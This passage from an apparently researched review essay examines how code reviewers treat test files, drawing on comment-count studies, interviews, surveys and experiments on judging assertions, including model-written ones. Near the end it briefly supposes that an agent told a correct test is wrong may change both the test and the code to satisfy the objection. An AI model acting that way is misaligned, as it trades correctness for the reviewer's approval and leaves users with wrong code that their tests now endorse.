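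The position and size of test files might explain some of the gap, but not all of it, at least in Java projects. Review tools list files alphabetically, which tends to put tests last, and reviewers comment less on files further down. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. The model accounts for each file's position, the lines added and deleted, and the number of people commenting. With these factors equal, a test file's odds of getting any comment were roughly half those of other files ($e^{-0.707} \approx 0.49$). Moving a file from the top of the list to the bottom cut the odds by about 30%.

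### What silence can mean

A comment on a particular line is good evidence that somebody looked at the file. The absence of a comment is evidence of very little, because the chance of a comment is the product of two quantities that the records don't separate:

$$\Pr(\text{comment}) = \Pr(\text{read}) \times \Pr(\text{comment} \mid \text{read})$$

The drop from 43% to 29% in mixed changes on Gerrit could mean that reviewers read every file but found something to say about a third less often when the file was a test. It could also mean that they were equally likely to comment on any file they read, but read test files about a third less often. The counts fit either explanation, and show only that somebody read at least 29% of the test files.

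A reviewer may read a test and say nothing because the test is right. Sun and colleagues note that GitHub reviewers who are satisfied with the code often leave no comment. But some reviewers say in interviews that they skip test files, so neglect surely explains some of the missing comments. Nobody can tell from the comments how much it explains.

Comments can also make a review look more careful than it was. About one in ten comments on test files was a social remark, such as "Great suggestion!" or "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

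Both counts also leave out pull requests that no reviewer commented on. Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests, but only 26,685 (12%) had any review comment from a person. Sun and colleagues kept less than a third of their 213,511, excluding those without reviewer comments and some others. Across all pull requests in the six projects, the share of test files with a comment must therefore be lower than 27%, and is probably much lower.

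Researchers know about these problems but still use comments because they have nothing better at this scale. For example, *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of changed files with a comment as a proxy for how thorough a review was. By that measure, a reviewer who carefully reads ten correct test files and approves them without comment scores the same as one who never opened them.

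Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment using what might be a better measure, a log of how long each file was visible on the screen. Their 106 participants reviewed a change that spanned five files. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes. This measure includes silent reading, although a file can be on the screen while the reviewer thinks about something else. The large studies of everyday reviews did not log which files were visible.

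### What the comments are about

Both teams also read a random sample of comments on test files and sorted them by topic.

| Topic | Spadini and colleagues, 600 comments | Sun and colleagues, 770 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the code | 35% | 54.8% |
| Understanding the code | 32% | 20.4% |
| Social remarks | 11% | 8.6% |
| Defects | 9% | 5.5% |
| Passing on knowledge | 4% | 4.2% |
| Everything else | 9% | 6.6% |

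For a reader who wants to know whether review catches tests that demand the wrong behaviour, the important number is how many comments concerned wrong assertions. Spadini and colleagues mention these under two headings. They made up 6% of the comments on improvement and 14% of the comments on defects:

$$600 \times (0.35 \times 0.06 + 0.09 \times 0.14) \approx 13 + 8 = 21$$

Rounding inflates the total slightly, and the actual figure is closer to 20, or 3.4% of the sample. The example given from the improvement group is a request to replace `assertTrue(equals())` with `assertEqual`, which checks the same thing but gives a clearer message when it fails. The number of comments about an incorrect assertion may therefore be closer to 8 in 600.

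Spadini and colleagues found about 182,000 comments on 125,000 test files, counting a file again each time a new change included it. If the sample is typical, reviewers pointed out a defective assertion about once for every 50 of those files. That estimate comes from only 8 cases, so the true rate could easily be half or double this. The rate also doesn't measure how good the reviewers were at finding wrong assertions, because nobody knows how many there were.

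A machine can report most of the other defects. Spadini and colleagues classed 43% of the defect comments as severe, meaning that the test fails completely because of a wrong starting value, a wrong file path or a misused mock. These failures are false alarms, since the fault is in the test. Sun and colleagues likewise define the category mainly by a reviewer's worry that the test may fail when it runs, though they include invalid assertions. In one example, a TensorFlow reviewer warned that a test expected the wrong type of error and had already failed in internal testing. A test whose assertion agrees with faulty code passes, so running it does not reveal the problem.

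Comments about defects make up a low share of code review comments in general, not only in reviews of tests. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) cites earlier work that found three comments about maintainability for every one about what the code does.

Sun and colleagues conclude that GitHub reviewers are more superficial than Gerrit reviewers because they comment more on improvements and less on defects and understanding. The categories are too loosely defined to support much of this. When the two people sorting the comments into 18 narrower categories first compared their labels, they agreed on only 50.7% of the comments, and they needed six rounds to reach 77%. They also counted polite suggestions phrased as questions, such as one beginning "Could you wrap", as improvements. If the earlier Gerrit study put more of these under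 understanding, that alone would shift comments between the two categories. Improvements and understanding together make up 67% of the Gerrit sample and 75% of the GitHub sample, a much smaller difference than the two categories show separately.

### Which file gets the first comment

Reading the tests first would at least ensure that a tired reviewer gets to them. To see how often reviewers do this, Sun and colleagues checked where the first review comment fell in 6,166 pull requests that changed both production and test files. It was on production code in 74.33% of them. The more production code a pull request changed, the less often the first comment was on a test.

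They interpret this as a preference for looking at production code first. They may be right, but the number is weak evidence for it. In their full set of mixed pull requests, 76% of all comments were on production files, so a comment picked at random would land on production code about as often as the first comment did. A reviewer may also read the tests first, find nothing to object to, and leave the first comment on the production code.

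Bouraffa and colleagues studied the full sequence of first-round review comments on 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. In 10,377 of them (44.6%), the reviewer departed at least once from GitHub's alphabetical file order. Of these, 4,059 involved both test and production files, and in 1,188 of those (29%) the reviewer commented on all the test files before any production file. Most of the others began with production code.

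That 29% covers only reviewers who jumped around in the list. Most of those who went straight down it presumably commented on production code first, because tests usually come late in the list. The share of all reviews that start with the tests is therefore probably lower, as far as comments can show. Bouraffa and colleagues also required at least two comments on code in each pull request, which leaves out the most cursory reviews.

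### Continuous integration and the discussion of tests

Continuous integration gives reviewers a reason to say less about tests, since a server has already run them and reported that they passed. Most studies of whether it reduces discussion count comments on production and test code together, and their results conflict.

Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted Travis CI, then the most popular continuous integration service on GitHub. People discussed pull requests less after projects adopted it, even when the analysis controlled for how many times authors updated the pull requests. By contrast, Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, examined 578,000 automated builds and found that new people were more likely to join a review after a build had passed. This doesn't necessarily mean that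 passing builds encourage discussion, because reviewers may wait until a change works before they look at it.

GitHub launched its own automation service, GitHub Actions, in 2019. Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Actions*, compared the year before and the year after adoption in 662 projects. The number of comments on merged pull requests fell very slightly at adoption and then rose slowly, while the number on rejected ones began to decline. When they looked only at Actions used for continuous integration, they found no significant change for merged pull requests, but comments on rejected ones still declined.

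Sun and colleagues asked about test files in particular. For each of their six projects, they found the date on which a settings file for GitHub Actions first appeared. They left out the 15 days on either side and calculated the odds ratio between production and test files for twelve 30-day periods before and twelve after. Then they fitted this model:

$$\ln(\text{odds ratio}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{time} + \beta_2\,\text{after} + \beta_3\,\text{time after} + \text{controls}$$

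"After" is 0 before adoption and 1 from then on, so $\beta_2$ measures a jump at adoption and $\beta_3$ measures a change in the trend. The controls account for differences between projects and for the share of test files in the average pull request. A positive $\beta_2$ would mean that reviewers' comments shifted towards production code.

With all six projects, the estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.283 and not significant (p = 0.537). Sun and colleagues then dropped VSCode because it was so unlike the others, and the estimate rose to 0.329 and became significant (p = 0.007). This corresponds to an odds ratio about 39% higher after adoption. The trend did not change in the following months.

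The two estimates are almost the same size, but judging by the p-values, the standard error was nearly four times as large with VSCode included. The result for all six projects is therefore compatible with anything from a halving of the odds ratio to a tripling, so it doesn't show that GitHub Actions had no effect.

It is harder to judge whether dropping VSCode was fair. Sun and colleagues justify it by the project's unusual level of attention to tests, but the model already allows each project its own level. A better reason would be that VSCode had so few comments on tests that a handful more or fewer in a month could change its odds ratio substantially. To their credit, they report results both with and without VSCode, but they decided to drop it after seeing the data, and a significant result that depends on leaving out one project in six needs confirmation.

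The paper also tracks each project separately, using the monthly median share of changed test files with a comment and the median number of comments per test file. Both measures fell at adoption in Pandas and Spark, and kept falling in Spark. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the medians were at or near zero both before and after adoption, so they had almost no room to fall. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim of a "sharp pivot toward production code" and medians that reached zero.

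Even the declines in Pandas and Spark may have another cause. Both projects adopted GitHub Actions in the second half of 2019, so the year after adoption includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted many people's work. The adoption date is also a rough marker, because a project may first use GitHub Actions for something unrelated to tests. Wessel and colleagues describe an astronomy project, Gammapy, that adopted an Action to greet newcomers. Other projects moved to GitHub Actions from an older service that already ran their tests automatically.

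A drop in comments would matter more if reviewers had stopped questioning the expected values than if they had only stopped asking whether a test runs, which the server now checks. Sun and colleagues drew half of their 770 comments from the year before adoption and half from the year after, so they could compare topics. The mix of topics did not change significantly (p = 0.184). Comments about defects fell from about 28 to 14, but this is one of six categories, and the numbers are too small to distinguish a real decline from chance.

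## Interviews and surveys: why reviewers pass over tests

Asking reviewers is the simplest way to find out whether they read the test files they don't comment on. For the same 2018 study that counted comments on Gerrit, Spadini and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who review code as part of their daily work. Three came from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, one from another open-source project, and eight from six companies. The main questions were why reviewing test files matters, how the developers do it, how it differs from reviewing production code and what makes it difficult.

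Five of the 12 said that they sometimes don't look at the test files, because it is enough that the files are there. One of them, from OpenStack, said that seeing a test file makes you trust the code and the developer who wrote it, and added, "maybe we trust too much sometimes". Twelve interviews are too few to estimate how often reviewers skip test files, but they show why some reviewers do.

### Bugs that nobody gets a call about

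A developer on Eclipse said reviewers pass over tests because managers call about bugs in production but not about bugs in tests. Another developer, at a company, said that a good bonus depends on getting features into production. This developer predicted that if the company punished bugs and bad practice instead, people would discuss tests far more than production code.

This attitude makes some sense for false alarms, which mostly waste developers' time, but less for silent errors. If a test accepts the wrong discount, customers pay the wrong price. The manager does call then, but about the production code, and presumably nobody asks who approved the test.

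Tests are also harder to review than they look. Most of them are new code, which three interviewees found harder to judge than edits. The Eclipse developer explained that an edit gives the reviewer something to ask about, such as why a line has changed from "greater than" to "less than". A new test has no earlier version to compare it with. In the discount example, a reviewer might well question an edit that changes an expected price from 90 to 100, but would have no such prompt when reading a new test that expects 100. Reviewers also have more to read, since by one interviewee's count a function that adds two numbers may need about fifteen test cases.

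Review tools at the time made this worse because they didn't show a test beside the code it tests. Reviewers had to match files by name, guess which test covered which function, and look for variables the test had set up elsewhere. Two of the 12 avoided this by opening the whole change in their own editor, where they could follow references and run the tests. That works only if the project is small enough to set up on the reviewer's machine.

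When these developers did read tests, their main concern was whether the tests covered every path through the production code. When they complained about assertions, it was because some were hard to understand. Spadini and colleagues don't mention anyone working out an expected result from the request and comparing it with the test, though one interviewee described the problem this check would catch. This developer would have preferred to start each review with the tests, but found them too poor because authors "test what they implemented and not what they should have implemented". The bottom row of the kettle table shows the same problem, which in this case came from human authors.

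Seven of the 12 said they start with production code and three with tests. Two of those three were among the five who sometimes don't open the test files, so people's descriptions of their own routines may not be fully accurate.

### Tests first or production code first

A year later, in *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) asked more developers what order they read files in. They interviewed nine people who had just taken part in their experiment on review order and had agreed to a follow-up. The interviewer asked about their usual steps before revealing what the study was about. The researchers also ran a separate anonymous survey, asking how often people start from test files rather than production files, and why. They shared it through Reddit, other social media and their own contacts, and received 103 valid responses.

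Only 5% of respondents always started with the tests, 13% almost always did, 42% sometimes did, 27% almost never did and 13% never did. The survey excluded anyone who said they don't review test files, so it can't measure how many people skip tests, and the respondents probably care about tests more than most developers do.

| Reason in the survey | Where it leads reviewers to start | Respondents |
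|---|---|---|
| Tests give a short overview of what the code should do | Tests | 18 |
| Production code is the "real change" and matters more | Production code | 16 |
| The review tool lists production files first | Production code | 15 |
| Tests follow from production code | Production code | 13 |
| It depends on how well the reviewer knows the code | Either | 6 |
| Tests are often too poor to learn from | Production code | 4 |
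| Starting with tests leads to better tests | Tests | 3 |

The order in which the tool lists files affects many reviewers, though it isn't really an argument for or against starting with tests. About a third of those who don't start with tests said they follow the list. Two interviewees did so for a sensible reason, to avoid missing a file. Tiredness also plays a part. One respondent admitted to getting sloppier as a review goes on, and would rather be sloppy with the tests than with the production code.

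Reviewers can't judge a test before they understand the change. One respondent wrote that it makes no sense to ask whether tests check the right conditions without first knowing "what the code is supposed to do". This is the best argument for starting with production code, but it doesn't justify doing so, because a reviewer who takes the rule from the code may come to expect the wrong price, as in the discount example.

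One interviewee reads the production code first to work out how it could fail, then checks which of those failures the author tested. This is a good way to find missing cases, so production code is a useful source of inputs to check, though a bad source of expected results.

People who start with the tests run a similar risk. The 18 respondents who valued the overview were treating tests as documentation, which works only if the tests are right. A reviewer who reads a wrong assertion first may take it for the shop's rule. The six who choose their order by familiarity may be most at risk, because they read the tests first when they don't know the code and are least able to notice that a test is wrong.

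Reviewers who haven't read the request can be misled whether they start with the tests or the production code. All 12 developers in the 2018 interviews said they start by reading the description of the change or any documents attached to it. Reading the description first helps much less if the agent wrote it.

### What developers say about tests that AI wrote

According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), checking whether an agent's tests capture the intent is extra work for the user. Few studies have asked developers whether they do this check. Most studies have asked about how people review AI-written code in general, and test files are only part of that code.

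Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Software Testing with Large Language Models*, interviewed 15 professional testers between October 2024 and January 2025. They contacted more than 45 people through their own networks and referrals, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or their employers' limits on using language models. The questions included "What challenges or concerns have you encountered when using LLMs for testing?" Nine of the 15 had seen models produce wrong, incomplete or inconsistent test material.

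The testers said they check a model's output before using it, but some of their criteria were loose. One accepts a model's rewrite of a test script if it makes sense, and another was impressed when a model produced what the tester would have written. A test that gets a boundary wrong can easily pass both checks. The models are now old, so the errors these testers saw may be less common today, but the habit of judging a test by whether it seems sensible doesn't depend on the model. *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of 64 practitioners, found a similar mix of approval for test generation and worry about incorrect output.

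Some people may also feel less responsible for tests they didn't write. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students said they felt less accountable for the correctness of ChatGPT's tests and were more inclined to accept them uncritically, a point that came up six times. Students have less at stake than professionals, but the difference may be small for professionals who aren't called about bugs in tests.

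*Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025) reports that 75% of respondents trusted language models to generate tests, compared with 53% for code and 55% for repairing programs. The survey had only 25 valid responses, 40% of them from students, and the questions about each task went only to respondents who had used a model for it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent survey of people who use agents. The researchers recruited developers in August and September 2026 through social media (mainly LinkedIn), referrals and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. Of 583 submissions, 203 passed screening for bots, duplicates and careless answers.

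Respondents rated how independently their agents work on each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). More than half (53%) gave testing a 4 or 5, the highest share for any activity, while 12% kept it under close supervision. But differences between activities explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 28% for differences between respondents. "Testing" could also include running tests, not just writing them.

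When reviewing an agent's code, 63% of respondents said they compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the changed lines and 38% rely on automated tests or continuous integration. The worrying case is a developer who lets the agent write the tests unsupervised and then relies on them to judge its code. The published figures don't show how many people do both, which could be anywhere from almost nobody to more than a third of the sample.

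*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked respondents to rate the statement "I create unit tests manually to verify correctness" for work with and without AI, and detected no difference. The paper takes this to mean that engineers are unwilling to give up control of unit tests. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and people who seldom wrote tests by hand before they had AI would also report no change. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which 61% of respondents used AI to generate tests.

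### Trust in the author, and trust in a green result

The OpenStack developer who skipped test files in 2018 was relying partly on the person who wrote them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that agents have undermined this reliance on the author at one large software company with widespread access to AI. For 24 interviews, they mostly approached the people who had commented on the most pull requests in two big repositories. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and used 2,590 responses, from about 9% of the people invited.

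Reviewers used to adjust their effort to the author's record. Now they often can't tell how closely the author looked at what the agent produced, and one interviewee said that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Reviewers don't seem to have time for that. In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. Asked how this had changed since AI began helping to write code, 47% said it happened more often and 19% said less often.

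In the survey item closest to tests, 40% of respondents said that pull requests "lacked evidence that it was adequately tested" at least half the time. Equal shares thought this had become more common (34%) and less common (34%) since AI-assisted coding. These answers are mildly reassuring about whether tests exist, but they are little evidence of whether the tests are right.

Interviewees mentioned changes that looked correct and passed tests or builds but had harmful effects that only someone who knew the product would foresee. One described an AI-written fix that solved the problem it was meant to solve but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

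Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. Reviewers need to consider intent to catch a wrong test, but the evidence that an agent misread the request may be a single number in an assertion, which a reviewer who now focuses less on low-level details could easily miss.

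Many reviewers also leave part of the review to another model. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review. Of those asked about its drawbacks, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on it.

### What people say and what they do

How careful developers appear in surveys depends heavily on the question. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. The two results are compatible, since someone can review most code carefully without reading every line before running it. Neither survey asked specifically about reading tests.

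The stakes also affect how closely developers review code. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), several developers said they are more lenient with code that is experimental or for internal use. "Vibe coding" is an extreme case, in which people describe what they want and accept what the model writes with little or no reading. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' online accounts, found that skipping quality checks was the most common practice (36%), ahead of testing or editing by hand (29%). However, people who post about vibe coding are hardly typical of professional reviewers.

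Self-reports can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, but they took 19% longer with them. Reviewers who think they check tests carefully could be similarly mistaken, and most people would rather describe themselves as careful.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) is an observational study of developers working with an agent, rather than an interview study. In 21 of 33 issues, the developers ran tests or examined execution logs themselves, and they tended not to think of the agent as a reviewer. But for 23% of their prompts, they relied on following the agent's work as it happened and did not then verify its changes or explanations. Even the more diligent checking was mostly running tests, which is different from reading them.

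## Experiments on judging whether an assertion is correct

To measure how often people judge assertions correctly, researchers give participants assertions already known to be right or wrong and count the mistakes. Surveys can show how carefully people say they check tests, but not how often their judgments are correct. The results also matter beyond test files, because some researchers want people to review assertions instead of code.

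### The case for reviewing behaviour instead of code

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) used language models to turn comments and other plain descriptions of a function into postconditions, which apply to every input. A person could then review a line or two stating what the function must do, and the computer would check the code against it.

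Because AI writes code faster than people can review it, *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes a research programme in which people approve tests and postconditions, and machines check the code against them. One example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want every repeated number gone, leaving 1, 3, 4. A model typically writes one short line of Python for this, and a reader could easily miss which meaning it implements. A test that shows the expected output makes the choice obvious.

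Some evidence supports the proposal. Postconditions written by models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants evaluated AI-written code correctly 84% of the time when a tool had them approve or reject example tests, compared with 40% without the tool. However, the bug figure comes from running the postconditions on code, so it doesn't show whether a person could have told the good postconditions from the bad ones.

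Lahiri regards this as the main unsolved problem, because only the user knows what they want. In one of Lahiri's examples, a model wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automatic check showed that an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements. The same check found several other errors that human labellers had missed.

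### Eighty-six programmers and 26 functions

Kaufman and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can judge such assertions. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, through three American universities and contacts at software companies. Each participant judged ten assertions in a survey that took 45 to 60 minutes.

The researchers used 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises for testing language models. For each function, they took one correct and one incorrect postcondition that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for the earlier study by Endres and colleagues. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one right answer. Participants saw the function, its docstring and one postcondition, sometimes with a comment explaining the postcondition. They judged how correctly and completely the postcondition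 described the function's behaviour, and reported how confident they were.

Participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The odds of a right verdict were 2.94 times as high for a correct postcondition, though the percentage was only 1.5 times as high. If half the postconditions in a set were correct, these rates would give right verdicts for about 61% of the set, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

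Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Time was a slightly better indicator of accuracy than confidence. Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models predicted accuracy. This doesn't rule out an advantage for reviewers who know the product, because nobody in the experiment had special knowledge of what the functions were for.

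The researchers designed the experiment to study comments, and registered only their predictions about comments in advance. They hadn't expected such a large gap between correct and incorrect postconditions. Such a surprise would normally need a second experiment to confirm it, but a 2012 experiment, described below, had already found the same gap.

### An assertion that nine in ten people accepted

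The widest gap was on a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. These are its two postconditions, with simpler variable names:

```python
# correct
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) \
    and result == sorted(set(result))

# incorrect
assert result == sorted(
    [x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
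```

Suppose `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4]. The only shared element is 1, so the right answer is [1]. The incorrect postcondition handles that answer as follows:

1. It takes the first 1 in `a`. This is in `b` and occurs once in the result, so the postcondition keeps it.
2. It takes the second 1 in `a` and keeps it for the same reasons.
3. It takes the 2, which is not in `b`, and drops it.
4. It compares the list it has built, [1, 1], with the result, [1]. They differ, so the postcondition rejects the right answer.

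The misleading part is `result.count(x) == 1`, which looks like the "no repeats" requirement. It checks for repeats in the function's result, which has none, and doesn't prevent repeats in the list the postcondition builds.

The docstring gives two example calls, and the incorrect postcondition passes on both because neither has a repeated value in the first list. One example repeats 5 in the second list, but that doesn't make the postcondition fail. A careful participant could therefore have tried both examples and become more confident that the postcondition was correct.

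Of the people who saw the correct version, 92% accepted it, and 90% of those who saw the incorrect version accepted that one. The correct version accepts an empty result for any two lists, which is the same weakness that the experts missed in Lahiri's example. It still counts as correct here because it never rejects a right answer.

Kaufman and colleagues give figures for four other functions. The table converts them all to acceptance rates.

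| Function | Accepted the correct postcondition | Accepted the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |

On the first three functions, people's verdicts barely depended on whether the postcondition was correct. They accepted both the correct and incorrect versions for `common` and rejected both for `match_parens`. The five functions are not typical, because the researchers picked the three with the largest gaps between accuracy on the two versions and the two with the smallest. With about 14 judgements per postcondition, each percentage is also rough. But the results for `any_int` show that people can judge some assertions well.

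### Five ways of deciding

To see how people reached their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for these five functions. The researchers identified five strategies, and most participants combined several. The table illustrates what could happen when someone applies each strategy to the incorrect postcondition for `common`.

| Strategy | What the reviewer does | Likely result on `common` |
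|---|---|---|
| Clause comparison | Matches each part of the assertion to a part of the description | "Sorted", "shared" and "no repeats" all seem to be there, so accepts |
| Logic walk-through | Follows the data through the assertion | Rejects only if they think of a repeat in the first list |
| Positive example | Looks for a case in which the assertion passes as it should | Both docstring examples pass, so accepts |
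| Negative example | Looks for a right answer that the assertion rejects | Finds [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], so rejects |
| Intuition | Decides that it looks right or wrong | Accepts |

Only a negative example proves that an assertion is incorrect, but people seldom started by looking for one. They used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault for some other reason. Reviewers with no such suspicion may therefore never look for a negative example.

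Clause comparison worked well when the error was a missing clause. For `any_int`, which checks among other things that its inputs are whole numbers, one participant immediately noticed that the incorrect postcondition lacked this requirement. The method fails on `common` because every requirement has a matching piece of code, but one piece does the wrong thing. It could miss an error in the "orders over 100" condition of the discount example for the same reason.

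People were wrong more often when they relied on intuition. They used it at least partly in 12 of the 50 judgements, which accounted for 7 of the 11 errors. Intuition may not have caused these errors, since people probably fall back on it when an assertion is too hard to work through.

The ten participants got 39 of the 50 judgements right (78%), although some of the functions were among the most misleading. Having to explain themselves may have made them more careful. They also all saw an accurate comment with each postcondition, but the main experiment gives little reason to think this helped.

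In the main experiment, the odds that people judged a postcondition correctly were about twice as high if it contained an arithmetic equality, and also about twice as high if it checked the type of a value. People did somewhat worse on postconditions of the form "if this, then that". These were among many exploratory comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But the result for equalities is encouraging for ordinary tests, most of which compare an output with a single expected value.

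### Explanations that didn't help

Agents often explain their assertions in comments, and it would be natural to expect a good explanation to help. Kaufman and colleagues predicted that it would. Language models wrote four kinds of comment for every postcondition, the researchers checked and labelled them by hand, and a fifth condition had no comment. For the correct postcondition of `common`, the comments differed as follows:

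- The exact comment said that every returned element is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats.
- The over-specified comment added a requirement that the postcondition does not make, that each element appears exactly once in both lists.
- The under-specified comment left out "no repeats".
- The incorrect comment added one requirement and left out others.

Comments gave no overall benefit, and even exact ones did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. Participants took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment, perhaps because they compared it with the postcondition.

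Under-specified comments lowered accuracy relative to exact ones, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (p = 0.037). Participants' verdicts were right 54.3% of the time with an under-specified comment and 62.7% of the time with no comment. Yet they were more confident with the under-specified comment, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. A short, slightly vague explanation may make readers feel that they understand the code and so look at it less closely.

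The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that comments don't help much. The researchers compared several conditions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a p-value of 0.037 could easily be due to chance. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from exact comments. Still, reviewers can't tell which kind of comment they are reading until they work out what the assertion does, and by then they no longer need the comment.

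### What gets past the reviewer

These accuracy figures make it possible to estimate how much a reviewer improves a set of assertions. Let $w$ be the share that are wrong before review, $r$ the chance that the reviewer accepts a right one, and $a$ the chance that they accept a wrong one. The share of wrong assertions among those accepted is

$$w' = \frac{w\,a}{w\,a + (1-w)\,r}$$

In the experiment, the share of correct assertions that reviewers accepted ($r$) was 0.739, and the share of wrong assertions they accepted ($a$) was 0.510. Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions, of which 20 are wrong. At these rates, a reviewer accepts about 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions falls from 20% to about 15% (10 of 69), but the reviewer also rejects about 21 correct assertions, or 26% of them.

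| Wrong before review | Wrong among those accepted | Right among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 91% |
| 10% | 7% | 83% |
| 20% | 15% | 68% |
| 40% | 32% | 44% |

A reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds that an assertion is wrong by $a/r$, or about 0.69, whatever share of assertions was wrong to begin with. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is right.

The right-hand column may be more discouraging. If few assertions are wrong, nearly all the ones the reviewer rejects are correct. A person who rejects a good test and then tries to prove it wrong will usually discover the mistake, though this takes some time. The consequences could be worse with an agent. If a reviewer objects to a test that correctly expects 90 dollars, the agent may change both the test and the code to satisfy the objection.

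Nobody knows the right value of $w$ for agents' tests in everyday work. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives a rough idea for postconditions. Of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 that passed a set of hand-written tests, 9.6% were found invalid when the researchers added automatically generated tests. A reviewer as accurate as the participants in the experiment would reduce this to about 7%. Claude 3.7 is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

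The calculation also assumes that people catch the same proportion of wrong assertions however rare they are. Half the assertions in the experiment were wrong. A reviewer who has approved fifty correct assertions in a row might well look less carefully at the next one.

### Differences from reviewing an agent's tests

The functions were short, and one assertion could describe most of what each did. Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse on larger programs. The code would probably be harder to read, but reviewers on a real project may know the intended behaviour better than a stranger reading a docstring.

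The researchers also argue that the age of the models doesn't matter, because the experiment measured human understanding. This is only partly convincing, because the kind of mistake people have to find depends on who wrote the assertion, even if their ability to read it doesn't. Newer models may leave fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones would be harder to spot. The selection of functions biases the sample in the same direction as the old models did, because each function had to have at least one incorrect postcondition, which favours functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found difficult.

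Most tests written by agents are examples such as `assert total_due(100) == 90`, which a reviewer can check with one calculation. A reviewer looking for a fault in a postcondition has to think of an input that exposes it. A single example test is therefore probably easier to judge than a postcondition, though a pull request may contain dozens of example tests.

The most serious difference is that participants could assume the function's code was correct. In that case a person is hardly needed, because a computer can run the function on thousands of inputs and report any result that the assertion rejects. It would soon try a list with a repeated element and expose the incorrect postcondition for `common`. A person is needed when the code may be wrong, but then they can't rely on the code to judge the assertion.

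### The same gap in 2012

In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues studied a similar task long before language models could write assertions. They used Daikon, a tool that monitors a program as it runs and proposes conditions, called invariants, that held every time. Invariants can serve as assertions, but some are false because the runs didn't include a case that violates them.

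Thirty students at two Korean universities each received one of three Java classes, which implemented a stack, a matrix and a polynomial function. They first wrote five invariants to get to know the code. Then they had 35 or 60 minutes to mark between 84 and 127 generated invariants as correct or incorrect on paper. Like the programmers in the later experiment, they could assume the code was correct.

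The students misjudged an average of 9% to 32% of the correct invariants and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university. They did better on correct invariants in all six combinations of class and university. Their results were strikingly close to the 2026 results, even though they had well under a minute per invariant and worked with a different language and a different kind of generator. An earlier study had found that incorrect invariants were relatively easy to weed out, but its participants had the help of a program-checking tool.

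Staats and colleagues looked for an explanation of the errors and mostly failed to find one. Grades, years of programming, the length of an invariant and the operators in it all had weak or inconsistent relationships with accuracy. Most invariants were neither easy for everyone nor hard for everyone. The study had only three to seven students per class in each group, so it could have missed moderate effects. Still, a tool is unlikely to solve the problem by leaving out one type of invariant, since no particular type accounted for the errors.

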